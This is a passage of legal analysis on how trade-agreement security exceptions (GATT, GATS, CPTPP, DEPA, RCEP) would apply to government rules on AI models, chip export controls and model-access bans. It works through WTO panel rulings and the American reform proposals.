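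The steel rulings are weaker evidence about other kinds of emergency. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports* (2022) asks how the panels would have decided if the United States had named a different emergency. The same blog's *If I were an Appellate Body* (2023) argues that the American disputes make sense only in light of the claim that security is beyond review. A government that fully argued its facts might do better.

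The United States appealed in January 2023. In its notice of appeal in Norway's case, it called national security issues "political matters not susceptible to review" (United States, 2023). Kobayashi (2024) explains in *United States — Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminium Products*, written for Japan's trade ministry, that the appeal in China's case kept WTO members from adopting the report in that case.

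### Hong Kong goods marked "China"

China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in June 2020. President Trump responded in July by finding that the territory no longer had enough autonomy for separate treatment. In August the American customs service ordered that goods from Hong Kong be marked "China". Hong Kong, a WTO member in its own right, complained. The panel in *United States–Origin Marking Requirement* found that the order breached a GATT rule against treating one member's goods worse than another's in marking.

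In *United States – Origin Marking Requirement* (2022), the United States did not at first identify which heading of the security exception it was relying on. The WTO panel held that a government must name the heading and prove that its conditions exist. The United States eventually invoked the emergency heading, so the panel had to decide how serious an emergency must be.

The panel began with dictionary definitions of the English word "emergency", which describe something that arises unexpectedly and demands immediate action. The French and Spanish versions of the treaty, which have equal authority, refer to "grave" international tension. Reading the three texts together, the panel concluded that an emergency is a situation "of the utmost gravity", amounting to a "breakdown or near-breakdown" in relations between states or other participants in international relations. The word "war" in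 the same clause supported this reading, under which an emergency need not be a war but must damage relations on a nearly comparable scale.

The panel compared its test to a thermometer, with friendly relations at one end and a complete breakdown at the other. Most political tensions, even serious ones, are too far from breakdown to count as an emergency. The further a situation is from war, the more a government has to explain. The panel looked only at how far relations had deteriorated and did not judge who was at fault.

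It was more lenient than the panel in the transit case in one respect, because it did not require an emergency to involve military interests or public order. It also accepted that an emergency may begin outside a country's own territory and relations, so a war between two countries could create one for a third.

The panel still rejected the American defence. Several governments had suspended extradition to Hong Kong or made it easier for its residents to emigrate, and the EU told the panel that there were significant signs of an emergency. But the United States and Hong Kong had kept up agreements on tax, parcel delivery and air services. Trade continued largely as before, at the same tariffs, and a 2020 American sanctions law expressly excluded restrictions on imports from Hong Kong. There was no evidence of measures against mainland China.

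A spokesman for the US Trade Representative (USTR) said the United States "does not intend to remove the marking requirement", The Spokesman-Review reported. The United States appealed this ruling too in January 2023, and USTR's *Origin Marking Requirement* lists the dispute as pending.

No panel appears to have ruled on a security exception since the reports of December 2022. Jaffe, writing in a Georgetown law journal in April 2026, treats those reports as the most recent. The lessons in Dinh's *Determining an emergency in international relations when invoking the security exception*, published in June 2026, still come from the Hong Kong dispute.

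The 2022 panel in *US – Origin Marking* thought its understanding of an "emergency in international relations" matched that of earlier panels, but its wording is stricter. The 2019 panel in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* included "heightened tension or crisis" in its definition, while the 2022 panel required at least a near-breakdown in relations between WTO members. A government that invoked the security exception for AI would rely on the 2019 definition, and its opponent would rely on the 2022 one.

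### The United States and China

The United States would have the best chance of showing that an emergency exists if it emphasised military danger. China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force, and the United States arms the island. A lawyer could call this a "latent armed conflict", another phrase from the 2019 definition. In December 2024 Matthew Axelrod, a senior Commerce Department official, said that American chip controls were meant to impede China's military modernisation, its weapons of mass destruction programmes and its ability to repress human rights. That month China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, citing their potential military uses.

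China could answer with the kind of facts that decided the Hong Kong case. The two governments have embassies in each other's capitals, and their companies trade on an enormous scale. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to firms at least half owned by companies on its blacklist. It soon agreed to suspend the extension for a year in return for easier access to Chinese minerals. Enemies do make bargains, but the United States will struggle to show that relations have nearly collapsed when it has suspended a security measure in exchange for minerals.

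Competition over AI also lacks the suddenness of an emergency. In the Hong Kong dispute, the United States itself defined an emergency as a dangerous situation that "arises unexpectedly and requires urgent attention", and it accepted that not every situation of concern qualifies. An emergency can last for years, as the conflicts in Ukraine and the Gulf did, but both began with events that a panel could date. Competition over AI has grown gradually since at least the middle of the last decade, and no comparable event marks the point at which it became an emergency.

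American statements about the purpose of the controls would make the defence harder. China's lawyers have already quoted the policy section of an American export control law, which mentions preserving American leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. A Commerce Department spokesman described the talks with Anthropic in June 2026 partly as a way to keep America ahead in AI. Competing economies normally want to stay ahead, and economic rivalry alone is not an emergency under the transit ruling.

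A panel would probably find no emergency between the United States and China on the facts of late 2026. A blockade of Taiwan or a clash between the two navies would quickly change that.

### Cyberattacks and the British tests

An AI-enabled cyberattack could create an emergency if it did enough damage to relations between states. Suppose a foreign government used an AI model to shut down another country's power grid in winter, killing people, and the attacked country expelled the attacker's diplomats and stopped trading with it. A panel would almost certainly find an emergency.

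Most cyberattacks fall short of an emergency in international relations. States routinely spy on one another and keep trading, so the theft of government files would seldom be enough, however skilful the AI. Attacks by criminals are also hard to fit, because a ransomware gang is not a participant in international relations in any ordinary sense. A quarrel with the state that shelters the gang could become an emergency, but only if relations with that state came close to breaking down.

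The emergency exception covers only measures "taken in time of" an emergency, so it does not cover a location rule adopted as a precaution. A government could adopt the rule again once an emergency began, but until then it would need another defence.

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The network had no planted weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs cost a median of $168 each. However, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

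These results are strong evidence of an essential security interest. A British minister could use them to name the models, the capability and the price of an attack, which is much more detail than Saudi Arabia gave when it cited terrorism and extremism. The caveats about the test would make little difference, because a panel does not measure the size of the danger at this stage.

An emergency in international relations is a condition of relations between states, so the test results are not evidence of one. The models' performance does not depend on how well governments get along. The tests also suggest cooperation, since a British agency could examine an American company's models without their safeguards. In the steel cases, a record of cooperation counted against the American defence. To establish an emergency, Britain would need to show that a particular state was using such models against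 it and that relations had nearly broken down as a result.

### China's complaint against American chip controls

The closest existing dispute is DS615, China's complaint about US chip controls. China requested consultations, the compulsory first step in a WTO case, on 12 December 2022, three days after the steel reports. The complaint concerns controls that the Commerce Department had issued that October on advanced chips, supercomputer components and chip-making equipment. The controls also limit what Americans may do for Chinese chipmakers, and they apply to some products that foreign companies make with American technology.

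China argues that the controls breach the GATT's most-favoured-nation rule and its ban on export restrictions, and also cites the WTO agreements on services, investment and intellectual property. According to its complaint, the American control list has 2,800 items, while lists agreed among governments have about 1,800. It accuses Washington of restricting civilian goods to preserve the American technological lead. The United States replied, as it did in the steel cases, that the WTO cannot review the matter. China expanded its complaint in 2023 and again in January 2025, but no panel has heard the case.

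Jaffe calls the legality of the controls "a surprisingly close call". He thinks the United States could easily state a security interest and connect the controls to it, but would have the most difficulty with the emergency heading. He therefore recommends that it also rely on the heading for military supplies. The panel in the Hong Kong case noted that, unlike the emergency heading, the headings for nuclear materials and military supplies do not refer to the gravity of a situation.

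To apply the military heading, Jaffe draws on a test that the legal scholar Kentaro Ikeda proposed in 2021. A panel would consider how likely the restricted item is to reach a military establishment, how militarily sensitive it is, how wide its range of uses is, and whether the country imposing the restriction faces military tension. Chips built to military specifications might count as "implements of war". For ordinary commercial chips, the United States would have to show a link to military supply. Jaffe thinks it could, because Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese military bodies had obtained Nvidia chips despite the ban.

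That evidence shows that commercial chips reach the Chinese army, but not that a sale to a Chinese hospital or games company serves to supply it. The United States could reply that its exporters cannot reliably tell civilian buyers from military ones, and that the heading covers any measure "relating to" military supply. This is a good argument for licences and checks on buyers, but a weaker one for refusing every sale.

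### Models that soldiers and civilians both use

The GATS security exception has no heading for arms, so a dangerous model falls under its military heading only if it is linked to a military establishment. That link is hard to define because armed forces can use the same general-purpose model as schools and law firms, often through the same kind of subscription.

On a narrow reading, the heading would cover only services to a military customer. A foreign army could then open accounts through a front company, and the word "indirectly" would mean little. A broad reading would cover any service that could strengthen an army, including electricity, accounting and language lessons. This is close to the American argument about "military potential" in 1949. Both readings have problems, so a panel would probably look for a test between them, something like Ikeda's factors.

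On those factors, an army would very likely be able to obtain an unrestricted model, since a subscription is cheap and only text has to cross the border. Military sensitivity would depend on the model. The British tests support restricting a model that can break into hardened networks, but not one that drafts letters. There is military tension between the United States and China, but not between the United States and Norway.

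The United States could therefore mount a good defence if it barred the Chinese armed forces and their contractors from such a model. Barring every user in China would be harder to justify, though the difficulty of identifying military users remotely would help the argument. The defence would fail if the United States barred all foreign users, because most of them are in friendly countries and have no connection to a hostile army.

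A cloud company that rents a computing cluster to a military laboratory abroad can also be supplying a military establishment, even though no hardware moves. Korea Economic Institute of America's *Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute* argues that an engineer who uses a foreign chip cluster remotely for long enough can gain the same capability as someone who received the chips.

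A government may also use the heading to protect its own forces. It could require any model its army uses to run at home on a domestic company's servers. It could not easily extend that requirement to every model on the market on the ground that the army might need them in a war, since the burden would fall mostly on civilian services. *The National Security Exception at the WTO* explains that the exception limits when a government may act but does not prescribe which instruments it may use. The government can therefore choose a hosting requirement, a ban or a licence, so long as the connection with military supply is real.

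### One rival or every foreign country

A panel deciding whether an emergency exists will look at which countries are involved. Russia's measures applied to traffic from Ukraine, and Saudi Arabia's policy was directed at Qatar. The American steel duties, however, also applied to Norway, a NATO ally with which the United States had no crisis.

Like the steel duties, the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models applied to allies as well as rivals. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) described it as the first export control to target specific AI models. The order shut out all foreign nationals, so a British hospital lost access on the same terms as a Chinese military institute. To defend it under the emergency heading, the United States would have to identify a crisis serious enough to explain excluding its own allies.

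The panel in the Hong Kong case accepted that an emergency need not be between the two parties to a dispute. If the United States and China were in a real emergency, a US ban on all foreigners might therefore pass, because a panel would ask only whether the ban was a plausible way to protect US security. The United States could argue that a narrower ban would not work, because a user in Beijing can go through a company in Singapore. Saudi Arabia had no such explanation for failing to prosecute beoutQ. A panel would consider the circumvention argument only if it first found that there was an emergency.

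Export controls on AI chips are also harder to defend under the security exception when they cover every country. In early March 2026 the Commerce Department circulated a draft rule that would have required a licence for almost all exports of AI chips, to any country, and withdrew it on 13 March. The controls at issue in DS615 are easier to defend because they are directed mainly at China.

However, a rule against a single country clearly breaches most-favoured-nation treatment, so the government will certainly need a defence. A defence under the general exceptions is stronger if the rule applies published criteria to every country, whereas a defence under the security exception is stronger if the rule names the state that poses the threat. A government that expects to rely on both should set general security standards for everyone and put any ban on a hostile state in a separate measure.

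### The four rules under the security exception

In peacetime, rivalry over AI does not justify requiring developers to train models at home, except for models they train for the armed forces. In a real emergency, a government could easily justify banning training in the hostile state or on clouds that state controls. It might even justify barring training in friendly countries' data centres, by arguing that enemy agents could reach the weights more easily there. The panel would not ask whether better security would have been enough.

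A rule that requires AI models to be hosted domestically has no defence today, except for military services. Even in an emergency, the government should avoid justifying the rule by the risk that weights will be stolen, because the rule creates more copies to steal. A better justification is continuity of service, since a model on local servers would keep working for hospitals and emergency services if an enemy cut undersea cables. That explanation is plausible whether the government is worried about one state or several, so the rule could apply to all foreign hosts.

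A defence ministry that buys for its own use does not need the GATS security exception, because the Government Procurement Agreement has its own, which does not require an emergency. If a state requires private companies to use trusted providers, the military heading of the GATS exception can cover defence contractors. To apply the rule to banks or supermarkets, the state would need an emergency in international relations. It could then exclude providers controlled by the hostile state, but it would have to explain further why it also excluded Japanese or Norwegian providers.

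A ban on model access aimed at one rival's armed forces and their suppliers has the best defence of any measure considered here, and that defence is available now. A ban on everyone in the rival country could be decided either way, much like DS615. A uniform ban on users abroad mostly needs no defence under the GATS. The June order also cut off foreign-owned businesses inside the United States. To defend that part, the government would have had to show an emergency, and it could not have done so.

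## Security clauses that a state may judge for itself

The GATS security exception gives a government little help in peacetime, because it covers only nuclear materials, military supply, and war or other emergencies. The security exceptions in the CPTPP and DEPA contain no such list and let a party apply any measure "that it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. Read literally, those words could excuse all four model rules, and any government could avoid the ban on server-location requirements by invoking security.

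Lawyers call a security clause self-judging if a state may judge for itself whether the clause applies. They use the term for clauses of very different strength, and they often disagree because one side uses it in a stronger sense than the other.

### Three degrees of self-judgment

In the weakest form, partial self-judgment, the government decides whether its measure is necessary, but a tribunal decides whether the circumstances listed in the clause exist. The transit panel read the GATT exception this way, although it also let governments define their own security interests as long as they did so in good faith.

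When a security clause lets a state judge for itself, subject to good faith, the government decides what its essential security interests are, whether something threatens them, and how to respond. A tribunal may review only whether the government really holds the view it states and is not using security as a pretext for another aim.

Immunity from review goes further, because a government can end the case by invoking the clause, even if everyone involved knows that the measure had nothing to do with security.

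Suppose a government bars foreign cloud companies from its market in peacetime and says national security requires it. Under partial self-judgment, it loses if the clause covers only wars and emergencies. Under self-judgment in good faith, it wins unless there is convincing evidence that the security reason is a pretext. Under immunity from review, it wins even if its trade minister has said publicly that the ban will protect a local company.

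| Clause | Does it list circumstances? | What a tribunal can review |
|---|---|---|
| GATT Article XXI, GATS Article XIV bis | Yes | Whether a listed circumstance exists, and good faith |
| RCEP Article 17.13, for the agreement in general | Yes, with some additions | The same, in principle |
| CPTPP Article 29.2, DEPA Article 15.2, USMCA Article 32.2 | No | Good faith only, on the better reading |
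| RCEP Articles 12.14 and 12.15, for server location and data transfers | No | Nothing |

RCEP is the clearest case of immunity, because its rule on security measures, in the text from the NUS Centre for International Law, ends by forbidding other parties to dispute "such measures". A complainant could argue that this phrase doesn't cover a dishonest measure, because the government did not really consider it necessary. Peng (2024), in *Data Network as Critical Infrastructure*, thinks that a government relying on RCEP's wording must still substantiate a good-faith belief in the threat. That may be right in principle, but nobody can enforce the duty before an RCEP panel.

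RCEP's general security clause is more conventional. It has a list like the GATT's but adds the protection of critical public infrastructure, whether publicly or privately owned. Peng points out that infrastructure and emergencies are under separate headings, so a government that wants to protect a power grid does not have to prove an emergency.

### Where the CPTPP clause came from

The CPTPP's wording comes from American investment treaties. According to the Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Essential Security for the United States in TPP and Beyond* (2015), the United States had long included security clauses in these treaties and made them explicitly self-judging in its 2004 model treaty. Negotiators included the clause in the Trans-Pacific Partnership. The CPTPP parties kept it after the United States withdrew, and Chile, New Zealand and Singapore then used the same words in DEPA.

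Article 29.2(b), in DFAT's *Exceptions and General Provisions*, protects measures that a party considers necessary "for the fulfilment of its obligations" on international peace and security, "or the protection of its own essential security interests". A panel would almost certainly treat the second half as a separate ground. The wording is a little clumsy, so a complainant could argue that "fulfilment of its obligations" governs both halves and that the clause excuses only measures that some other treaty requires. But governments rarely owe anyone an obligation to protect their own security.

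The CPTPP's negotiators appear to have left the GATT's list of circumstances out of Article 29.2 deliberately. They knew the GATT model, which governments still use when they want such a list. Australia, a CPTPP party, has a newer trade agreement with the United Arab Emirates whose security article, in the text DFAT publishes, lists circumstances, beginning with nuclear materials. A CPTPP panel therefore could not reasonably read the GATT's list into Article 29.2.

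### The American proposal of March 2026

In *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (USTR, 2026), issued in March just before a ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, the United States proposes that WTO members adopt an authoritative interpretation of the security exceptions in the GATT, the GATS and the agreement on intellectual property. Each member would determine for itself whether its action is necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances exists. A panel would not review these determinations and would only "note the invocation" in its report.

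The case for this position has five premises, about the text, sovereignty, the drafting history, state practice and the danger to the WTO. They differ in weight, and some are stronger for the CPTPP than for the GATS.

The United States reads "which it considers" as governing everything that follows, including the list. In a footnote to an earlier reform paper, USTR (2025) wrote that a member's security interests, whether they are essential, and what action it considers necessary are "subjective assessments that only a Member may make". That footnote does not mention the listed circumstances. The March proposal adds them, and this is the hardest part of the reading to defend. As Peng notes, the panel in a dispute over American steel duties treated the listed circumstances as "alternative endings to a complete sentence". A government must choose one of the endings, and a panel can check whether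 it fits the facts.

The CPTPP's security clause does not end in a list of circumstances, so the American argument from the text is much stronger there. But "considers" still describes a belief, and a panel can ask whether a government holds that belief without asking whether it is correct, much as a court can decide whether a defendant honestly thought a gun was loaded.

According to the March paper, each country has a sovereign right and responsibility to protect its essential security. Shaw (2026), in testimony to the House Ways and Means Committee, called the American position a "re-assertion" that the exception was always meant to be self-judging. The usual reply is that governments also exercise sovereignty when they sign treaties, and that a right to act is not a right to avoid the consequences. A government that loses a security dispute can keep its measure and accept those consequences.

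The Biden administration had partly conceded this point. The IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) reports that a December 2024 US paper proposed a similar interpretation but directed injured members to a "non-violation" claim. In such a claim, a government seeks compensation on the ground that a measure has deprived it of benefits it could expect under the treaty, even if the measure breaks no rule. The March paper's section on security does not mention non-violation claims, and the blog post raises the question of whether the Trump administration still accepts them. Without that remedy, the countries hurt by a security measure would bear the whole loss.

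The earlier reform paper also contains an argument that weakens the American case. Other members had compared self-judged security with self-declared developing-country status, which Washington wants to limit. USTR replied that development has measurable criteria and security does not. But outsiders can also establish whether there is a war or a breach of diplomatic relations. By USTR's reasoning, a panel should be able to review whether those circumstances exist, even if it cannot review a state's security interests.

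During the 1947 drafting, the American delegation voted against a wholly self-judging exception, and the transit panel relied on that vote. The legal historian Mona Pinchis-Paulsen, in a longer study of the archives published in 2020, likewise describes trade and military officials who wanted different things from the clause. Supporters of immunity can correctly answer that an internal vote binds nobody, but the vote makes it difficult for the United States to say that the exception was "always" self-judging in the American sense.

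The history matters much less to the CPTPP, whose clause comes from the 2004 model treaty.

**State practice.** The March paper claims that many members shared the American view over seven decades. A 2011 article by the law professor Roger Alford is the best-known defence of this premise. He found that governments had treated the exception as self-judging for some sixty years and had seldom abused it. Peng adds China as an example of restraint. It limited exports of raw materials and rare earths, some of them used in missiles and aircraft, and publicly gave security as one reason, but it did not invoke the security exception in either of the WTO cases that followed.

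Restraint is consistent with both views, since a government might hold back for fear that a panel would examine its reasons. The restraint has also weakened. By 2019, after Russia, the United States and others had begun to invoke the exception in litigation, the trade lawyer Tania Voon described it as "entering a new era". Newer treaties also suggest that the words "it considers necessary" do not by themselves prevent every challenge. If they did, RCEP's negotiators would not have needed to add that other parties shall not dispute the measure.

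The GATS negotiators could have settled whether a state may judge for itself when the security exception applies, but they did not. *Security Exceptions* (2025), a Jean Monnet Program teaching unit, has law students consider why governments copied the GATT model so closely nearly fifty years later. One plausible answer is that they could not agree on anything clearer and preferred an ambiguity that had caused little trouble.

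**The danger to the WTO.** The United States argues that security disputes draw the WTO into politics, and that they are futile because no member will withdraw a measure it considers essential. As a prediction, this is the most persuasive of the five premises. The United States has kept its Hong Kong marking rule, for example. But an argument about what members should agree to cannot show what they agreed to in 1994. Immunity from review would also harm the system, as the transit panel pointed out, because traders could no longer rely on any commitment.

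Most legal scholars doubted that these clauses were immune from judicial review long before the first ruling. Michael Hahn in 1991, Hannes Schloemann and Stefan Ohlhoff in 1999, and Dapo Akande and Sope Williams in 2003 all accepted that governments have wide discretion over their security, but not that it is unlimited. They disagreed with Alford partly on the law and partly on how far to trust governments. He thought good faith had worked without judges, while they doubted that an increasingly court-like WTO could leave one exception unreviewed.

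### Prospects in the reform talks

Under the WTO's founding agreement, three-quarters of the members, or at least 125 of 166, can adopt a binding interpretation, though in practice members look for consensus. The agreement also forbids them to use interpretations to get around the stricter procedure for amendments. Opponents would say that the American proposal does this, because it would remove a limit that panels have found in the text.

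The talks are not close to a vote. In October, members discussed reform on four tracks, none devoted to security: decision-making, development, fair competition, and foundational issues such as non-discrimination (WTO, 2026). Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) quotes an expert who called the October reports "soul destroying reading", and predicts at most some kind of outcome at the next ministerial conference, due in 2028.

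Even if members adopted the American text, it would not govern the CPTPP or DEPA. DEPA directs its tribunals to consider WTO rulings on the provisions it incorporates from the WTO agreements, which include the general exceptions but not the security exception. A tribunal would therefore have to interpret DEPA's security clause using its wording and general international law.

### What the International Court of Justice has said

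In 1986, the International Court of Justice remarked that Nicaragua's treaty lacked the GATT's "it considers" wording. This established only that the wording matters. The court had to apply such wording in 2008, in a case between Djibouti and France.

Djibouti asked France for the file on the death of Bernard Borrel, a French judge whose body was found in Djibouti in 1995. A treaty required the two countries to help each other in criminal matters, but either could refuse if "it considers" that compliance would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. The French investigating judge refused because the file contained notes from the intelligence services. France argued that it alone could make this decision.

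The court agreed that the clause gave France very considerable discretion, but held that France had to exercise it in good faith, as the law of treaties requires for every treaty. It found that the investigating judge's reasons fell within the clause, and did not consider whether France could have removed the sensitive pages and sent the rest. France did lose on a smaller point, because it had not given Djibouti the reasons for refusal that the treaty required.

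Judge Kenneth Keith wrote separately that good faith requires a state to use a discretionary power for the purpose for which the treaty grants it, and not to be guided by improper purposes or irrelevant factors. This is the most useful formula for trade disputes because it covers a government that uses a genuine security power to protect an industry.

The ruling is strong authority for good-faith review of the CPTPP clause, which has nearly the same structure. It is weaker authority on how much a government must disclose, because the CPTPP has no equivalent of the duty to give reasons, and Article 29.2(a) allows a party to withhold any information whose disclosure it determines to be contrary to its essential security interests.

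Good-faith review can also become too intrusive. In 2006, an investment tribunal hearing a claim by the American company LG&E against Argentina said that reviewing a self-judging clause for good faith would not differ significantly from an ordinary review of the merits. If that were right, the words "it considers" would add almost nothing. The International Court of Justice gave France much more discretion than this approach would allow.

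### Whether a CPTPP panel may review at all

A government that invoked Article 29.2 could still argue for immunity. USTR's *Exceptions and General Provisions*, an official summary of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, describes the exceptions as parallel to those in earlier American trade agreements. Some of those agreements grant immunity. In the agreements with Peru and South Korea, a footnote provides that if a party invokes the security clause, the panel "shall find that the exception applies".

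That comparison hurts the argument more than it helps. Article 29.2 has no such footnote, although the United States and Peru, which had already accepted one, both took part in the negotiations. The United States might reply that its footnotes begin with "for greater certainty", which signals that they only clarify the text, so leaving one out changed nothing. But eleven other governments also negotiated the agreement, and a panel must interpret the words that all the parties accepted.

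Elsewhere in the same chapter, the drafters explicitly kept some questions from panels. Article 29.6 lets New Zealand take measures it "deems necessary" to favour Māori, and excludes the interpretation of the Treaty of Waitangi from dispute settlement. Article 29.5 provides that an investor's claim against a tobacco control measure "shall be dismissed" if the government elects to deny investors the right to bring such claims. The security article contains no similar exclusion. Likewise, DEPA originally excluded four digital trade provisions from dispute settlement, but not its security clause.

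Australia and Singapore, both CPTPP members, took positions in the transit case that are also compatible with good-faith review. A CPTPP panel would therefore probably examine a security defence, but only lightly.

### Good faith and bad faith

A panel reviewing good faith can examine the government's stated reasons and whether the measure makes sense in light of them. It could borrow the tests of precision and plausibility from the transit and Saudi cases. Peng thinks a panel might find bad faith where security regulations substantially favour domestic goods or services.

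It is uncertain how demanding the panel should be. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen criticised the plausibility test in the transit case as circular and concluded from their economic analysis that Russia's restrictions should have been assessed more strictly. Their criticism matters more for the CPTPP than for the WTO, because a WTO panel also checks for an emergency, while a CPTPP panel has only the plausibility test. A CPTPP panel should therefore expect a clearer explanation in peacetime than Russia gave during a war on its border, though the text does not require it to.

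The obvious form of bad faith is to present a plan to build national champions as a security measure. Suppose a CPTPP government adopts the home-training rule and calls it a security measure. Three months earlier, the government had published an industrial strategy in which it promised to place two domestic companies among the world's leading AI developers. The rule exempts companies owned by the country's nationals, so they may still train abroad. Nobody consulted the security services, and ministers began to talk about theft only after Japan complained.

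No single fact in this example would be conclusive. Governments often announce industrial and security policies together, and a minister may recognise a good reason late. The exemption for domestic companies is the most damaging fact. If foreign data centres endanger model weights, they endanger those companies' weights too, and a government that honestly feared theft would protect the companies it cares about most. A panel would probably find that the government did not consider the measure necessary for security, and it could do so from the public record alone.

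The case is harder when a government sincerely regards a national champion as a security measure. It may believe that a country without its own AI developers cannot defend itself, and that foreign suppliers will cut it off in a crisis, as Anthropic's foreign customers were cut off in June 2026. Peng identifies this overlap of commercial and security motives as the main difficulty for the good-faith standard, and notes that American strategy has treated economic security as national security since 2017.

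Honesty alone would not be enough in such a case, because the interest must also be an "essential security" interest. Under the transit panel's definition, the government could protect a company that supplies its army or keeps its power stations running, but not an online shopping assistant on the theory that prosperity makes the country safer. A general-purpose model may serve both the army and online shoppers, and a panel would probably give the government the benefit of the doubt.

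### What a government would have to show

A party to the CPTPP or DEPA would need to do slightly more than invoke the clause. It should name the security interest, briefly explain how the rule protects it, and avoid features in the rule that contradict this explanation. It would not have to show an emergency, prove that no milder measure would work, or treat all countries alike.

The foreign-access ban is the easiest restriction to defend. A government that fears cyberattacks using its most capable models can point to published tests of what those models can do, and barring foreign users is an obvious response, even if it is too broad. The USMCA has a similar clause, so the United States could have invoked it against a Canadian complaint about the June 2026 order, though it would have had to explain more to the panel than it did to Anthropic. The Commerce Department's remark about keeping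 America ahead in AI would have hurt the US case by suggesting a mixed motive, but it probably would not have proved bad faith.

The government could defend the home-training rule as a way to protect model weights from foreign states that can seize a data centre. This explanation is plausible even where the rule bars training in friendly countries, provided that it covers domestic and foreign-owned developers equally.

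The state's choice of explanation matters most for the home-hosting rule. Preventing theft is a weak explanation, because the rule increases the number of copies of the weights. A state could make that mistake in good faith, but a panel could doubt that security officials had recommended the rule. Continuity of service is a better explanation for hospitals and emergency services, but the state would then need a separate reason to extend the rule to every consumer chatbot.

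The trusted-provider rule may need a defence under the CPTPP's procurement chapter, and Article 29.2 is available there because it applies to the whole agreement. Excluding foreign-controlled companies from police or defence systems is easy to explain as a security measure. But if a government also awarded points for locally made hardware, as the EU proposes for its own tenders, it would give a complainant evidence of industrial aims.

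The clause therefore leaves a large gap in agreements that otherwise restrict location rules more tightly than the GATS. Ali (2025) argues in *Data Localization, International Law Perspective* that the GATS itself does very little to stop governments from requiring local data storage, because its exceptions are so broad. After the steel and Hong Kong rulings, this is an exaggeration for the WTO, but it fairly describes the CPTPP when a government cites security and drafts carefully. A complainant may prefer the WTO for that reason. If a dispute arises under both DEPA and the WTO agreement, DEPA lets the complainant choose the forum, but it can then use only that one.

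### Narrower clauses or more cooperation

Peng (2023), in *Digital Economy and National Security*, argues that the WTO's exceptions are too narrow because they are meant for sudden crises, whereas cyber risks are routine and lasting, a point she takes from Benton Heath's 2020 article in the Yale Law Journal. She also argues that the CPTPP's clause is so open that it invites abuse. She proposes that governments agree on a definition of critical infrastructure and use it to test security claims. A measure that protects such infrastructure would pass the plausibility test far more easily than other measures.

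Peng's test, which measures how much a country relies on a system, would work well for the home-hosting rule, where it would separate a hospital's diagnostic model from a model that writes advertisements. It suits the home-training rule badly, because a training cluster may be running a model that nobody uses yet. The danger there lies in what a thief could do with the weights. For frontier models, the harm a system could cause is at least as important as how much a country relies on it.

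Ciuriak (2025), in *Report of the Track 1.5 Process to Review and Update the CPTPP*, recommends considering new security language for the CPTPP that would cover risks from connected devices outside emergencies and respond to economic coercion. The CPTPP does not need the first change, since Article 29.2 already applies without an emergency. New language would be more useful if it added duties, for instance to notify a security measure, state its purpose and review it after a fixed period. A government acting honestly could meet those duties easily, but they would be harder for one that invented its reasons later.

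*International Trade Law in the Age of Data Securitization*, a 2026 article in the Journal of World Trade, examines the exceptions in trade agreements for security and for legitimate public policy objectives. It concludes that both types involve a trade-off between government discretion and predictability for business. Better drafting can change the balance but cannot remove the conflict. The article therefore proposes that governments keep legal safeguards but also cooperate by making their data rules more transparent, agreeing on when a state may legitimately obtain data held by private companies, and developing a shared understanding of their security concerns.

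The proposal about government access is the most relevant to AI, because fear of foreign legal orders motivates both the trusted-provider rule and much of the case for domestic hosting. The OECD countries adopted a declaration on the subject in 2022, but it concerns personal data and does not cover model weights. An agreement by governments not to seize weights stored on their territory, and not to cut off paying customers without notice, would remove the reason for many restrictions between allies. The American order of June 2026 harmed the countries with which such an agreement is feasible.

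Cooperation offers much less where the threat comes from a rival. The United States and China would not believe each other's promises not to seize model weights, and neither would publish the intelligence behind its restrictions. The trade lawyer Neha Mishra argued in 2020 that the WTO's security exception is poorly suited to everyday cybersecurity rules and that governments need to cooperate on cybersecurity. That advice fits routine cases, but for rivals, a clause that permits a targeted restriction and lets a panel check for pretexts is probably the most a trade agreement can provide.

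## Who could bring a case and what a ruling would do

Only governments can sue under these treaties, so a developer shut out by a location rule has to persuade its own government to bring a case. Article 28.22 of the CPTPP also bars each member from letting companies use its courts to sue another member for breaching the agreement.

Under both the WTO and the CPTPP, a complainant must normally allow 60 days for consultations before requesting a panel. The United States lifted its June 2026 order against Anthropic's models after 18 days, so no government could have reached a panel while the order was in force. Neither system normally makes a government pay for past losses, so a short ban carries little legal risk.

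### Appeals at the WTO

A WTO panel report binds the parties only after the Dispute Settlement Body, which includes all WTO members, adopts it. Adoption is nearly automatic because members can block it only if all of them, including the winner, agree to do so. But this rule applies only if neither party appeals first, as the American delegation noted in USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026).

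Appeals go to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats and needs three members to hear a case. The United States has blocked all new appointments, and the body has had too few members to hear appeals since 11 December 2019. An appeal "into the void", as trade lawyers call it, now leaves a panel report without legal effect, so the loser has no duty to change its measure and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate.

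In February 2026, the United States appealed a panel ruling on its clean-energy tax credits, in a case China had brought. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reported that the United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for the 95th time on the same day. The EU, which wants the Appellate Body restored, also appealed a ruling that Indonesia had won, according to Third World Network.

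On 24 November 2026, Colombia presented the proposal to fill the Appellate Body's seats on behalf of 132 members, the 102nd time it had been put forward. The American delegation replied that the Appellate Body had created rights and obligations the members never agreed to, and cited 56 examples from 2000 to 2019 (WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026)). Some scholars made a similar complaint about the ruling that a ban is a quota of zero. Much of the case against the home-hosting rule depends on that ruling.

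### The substitute arbitration arrangement

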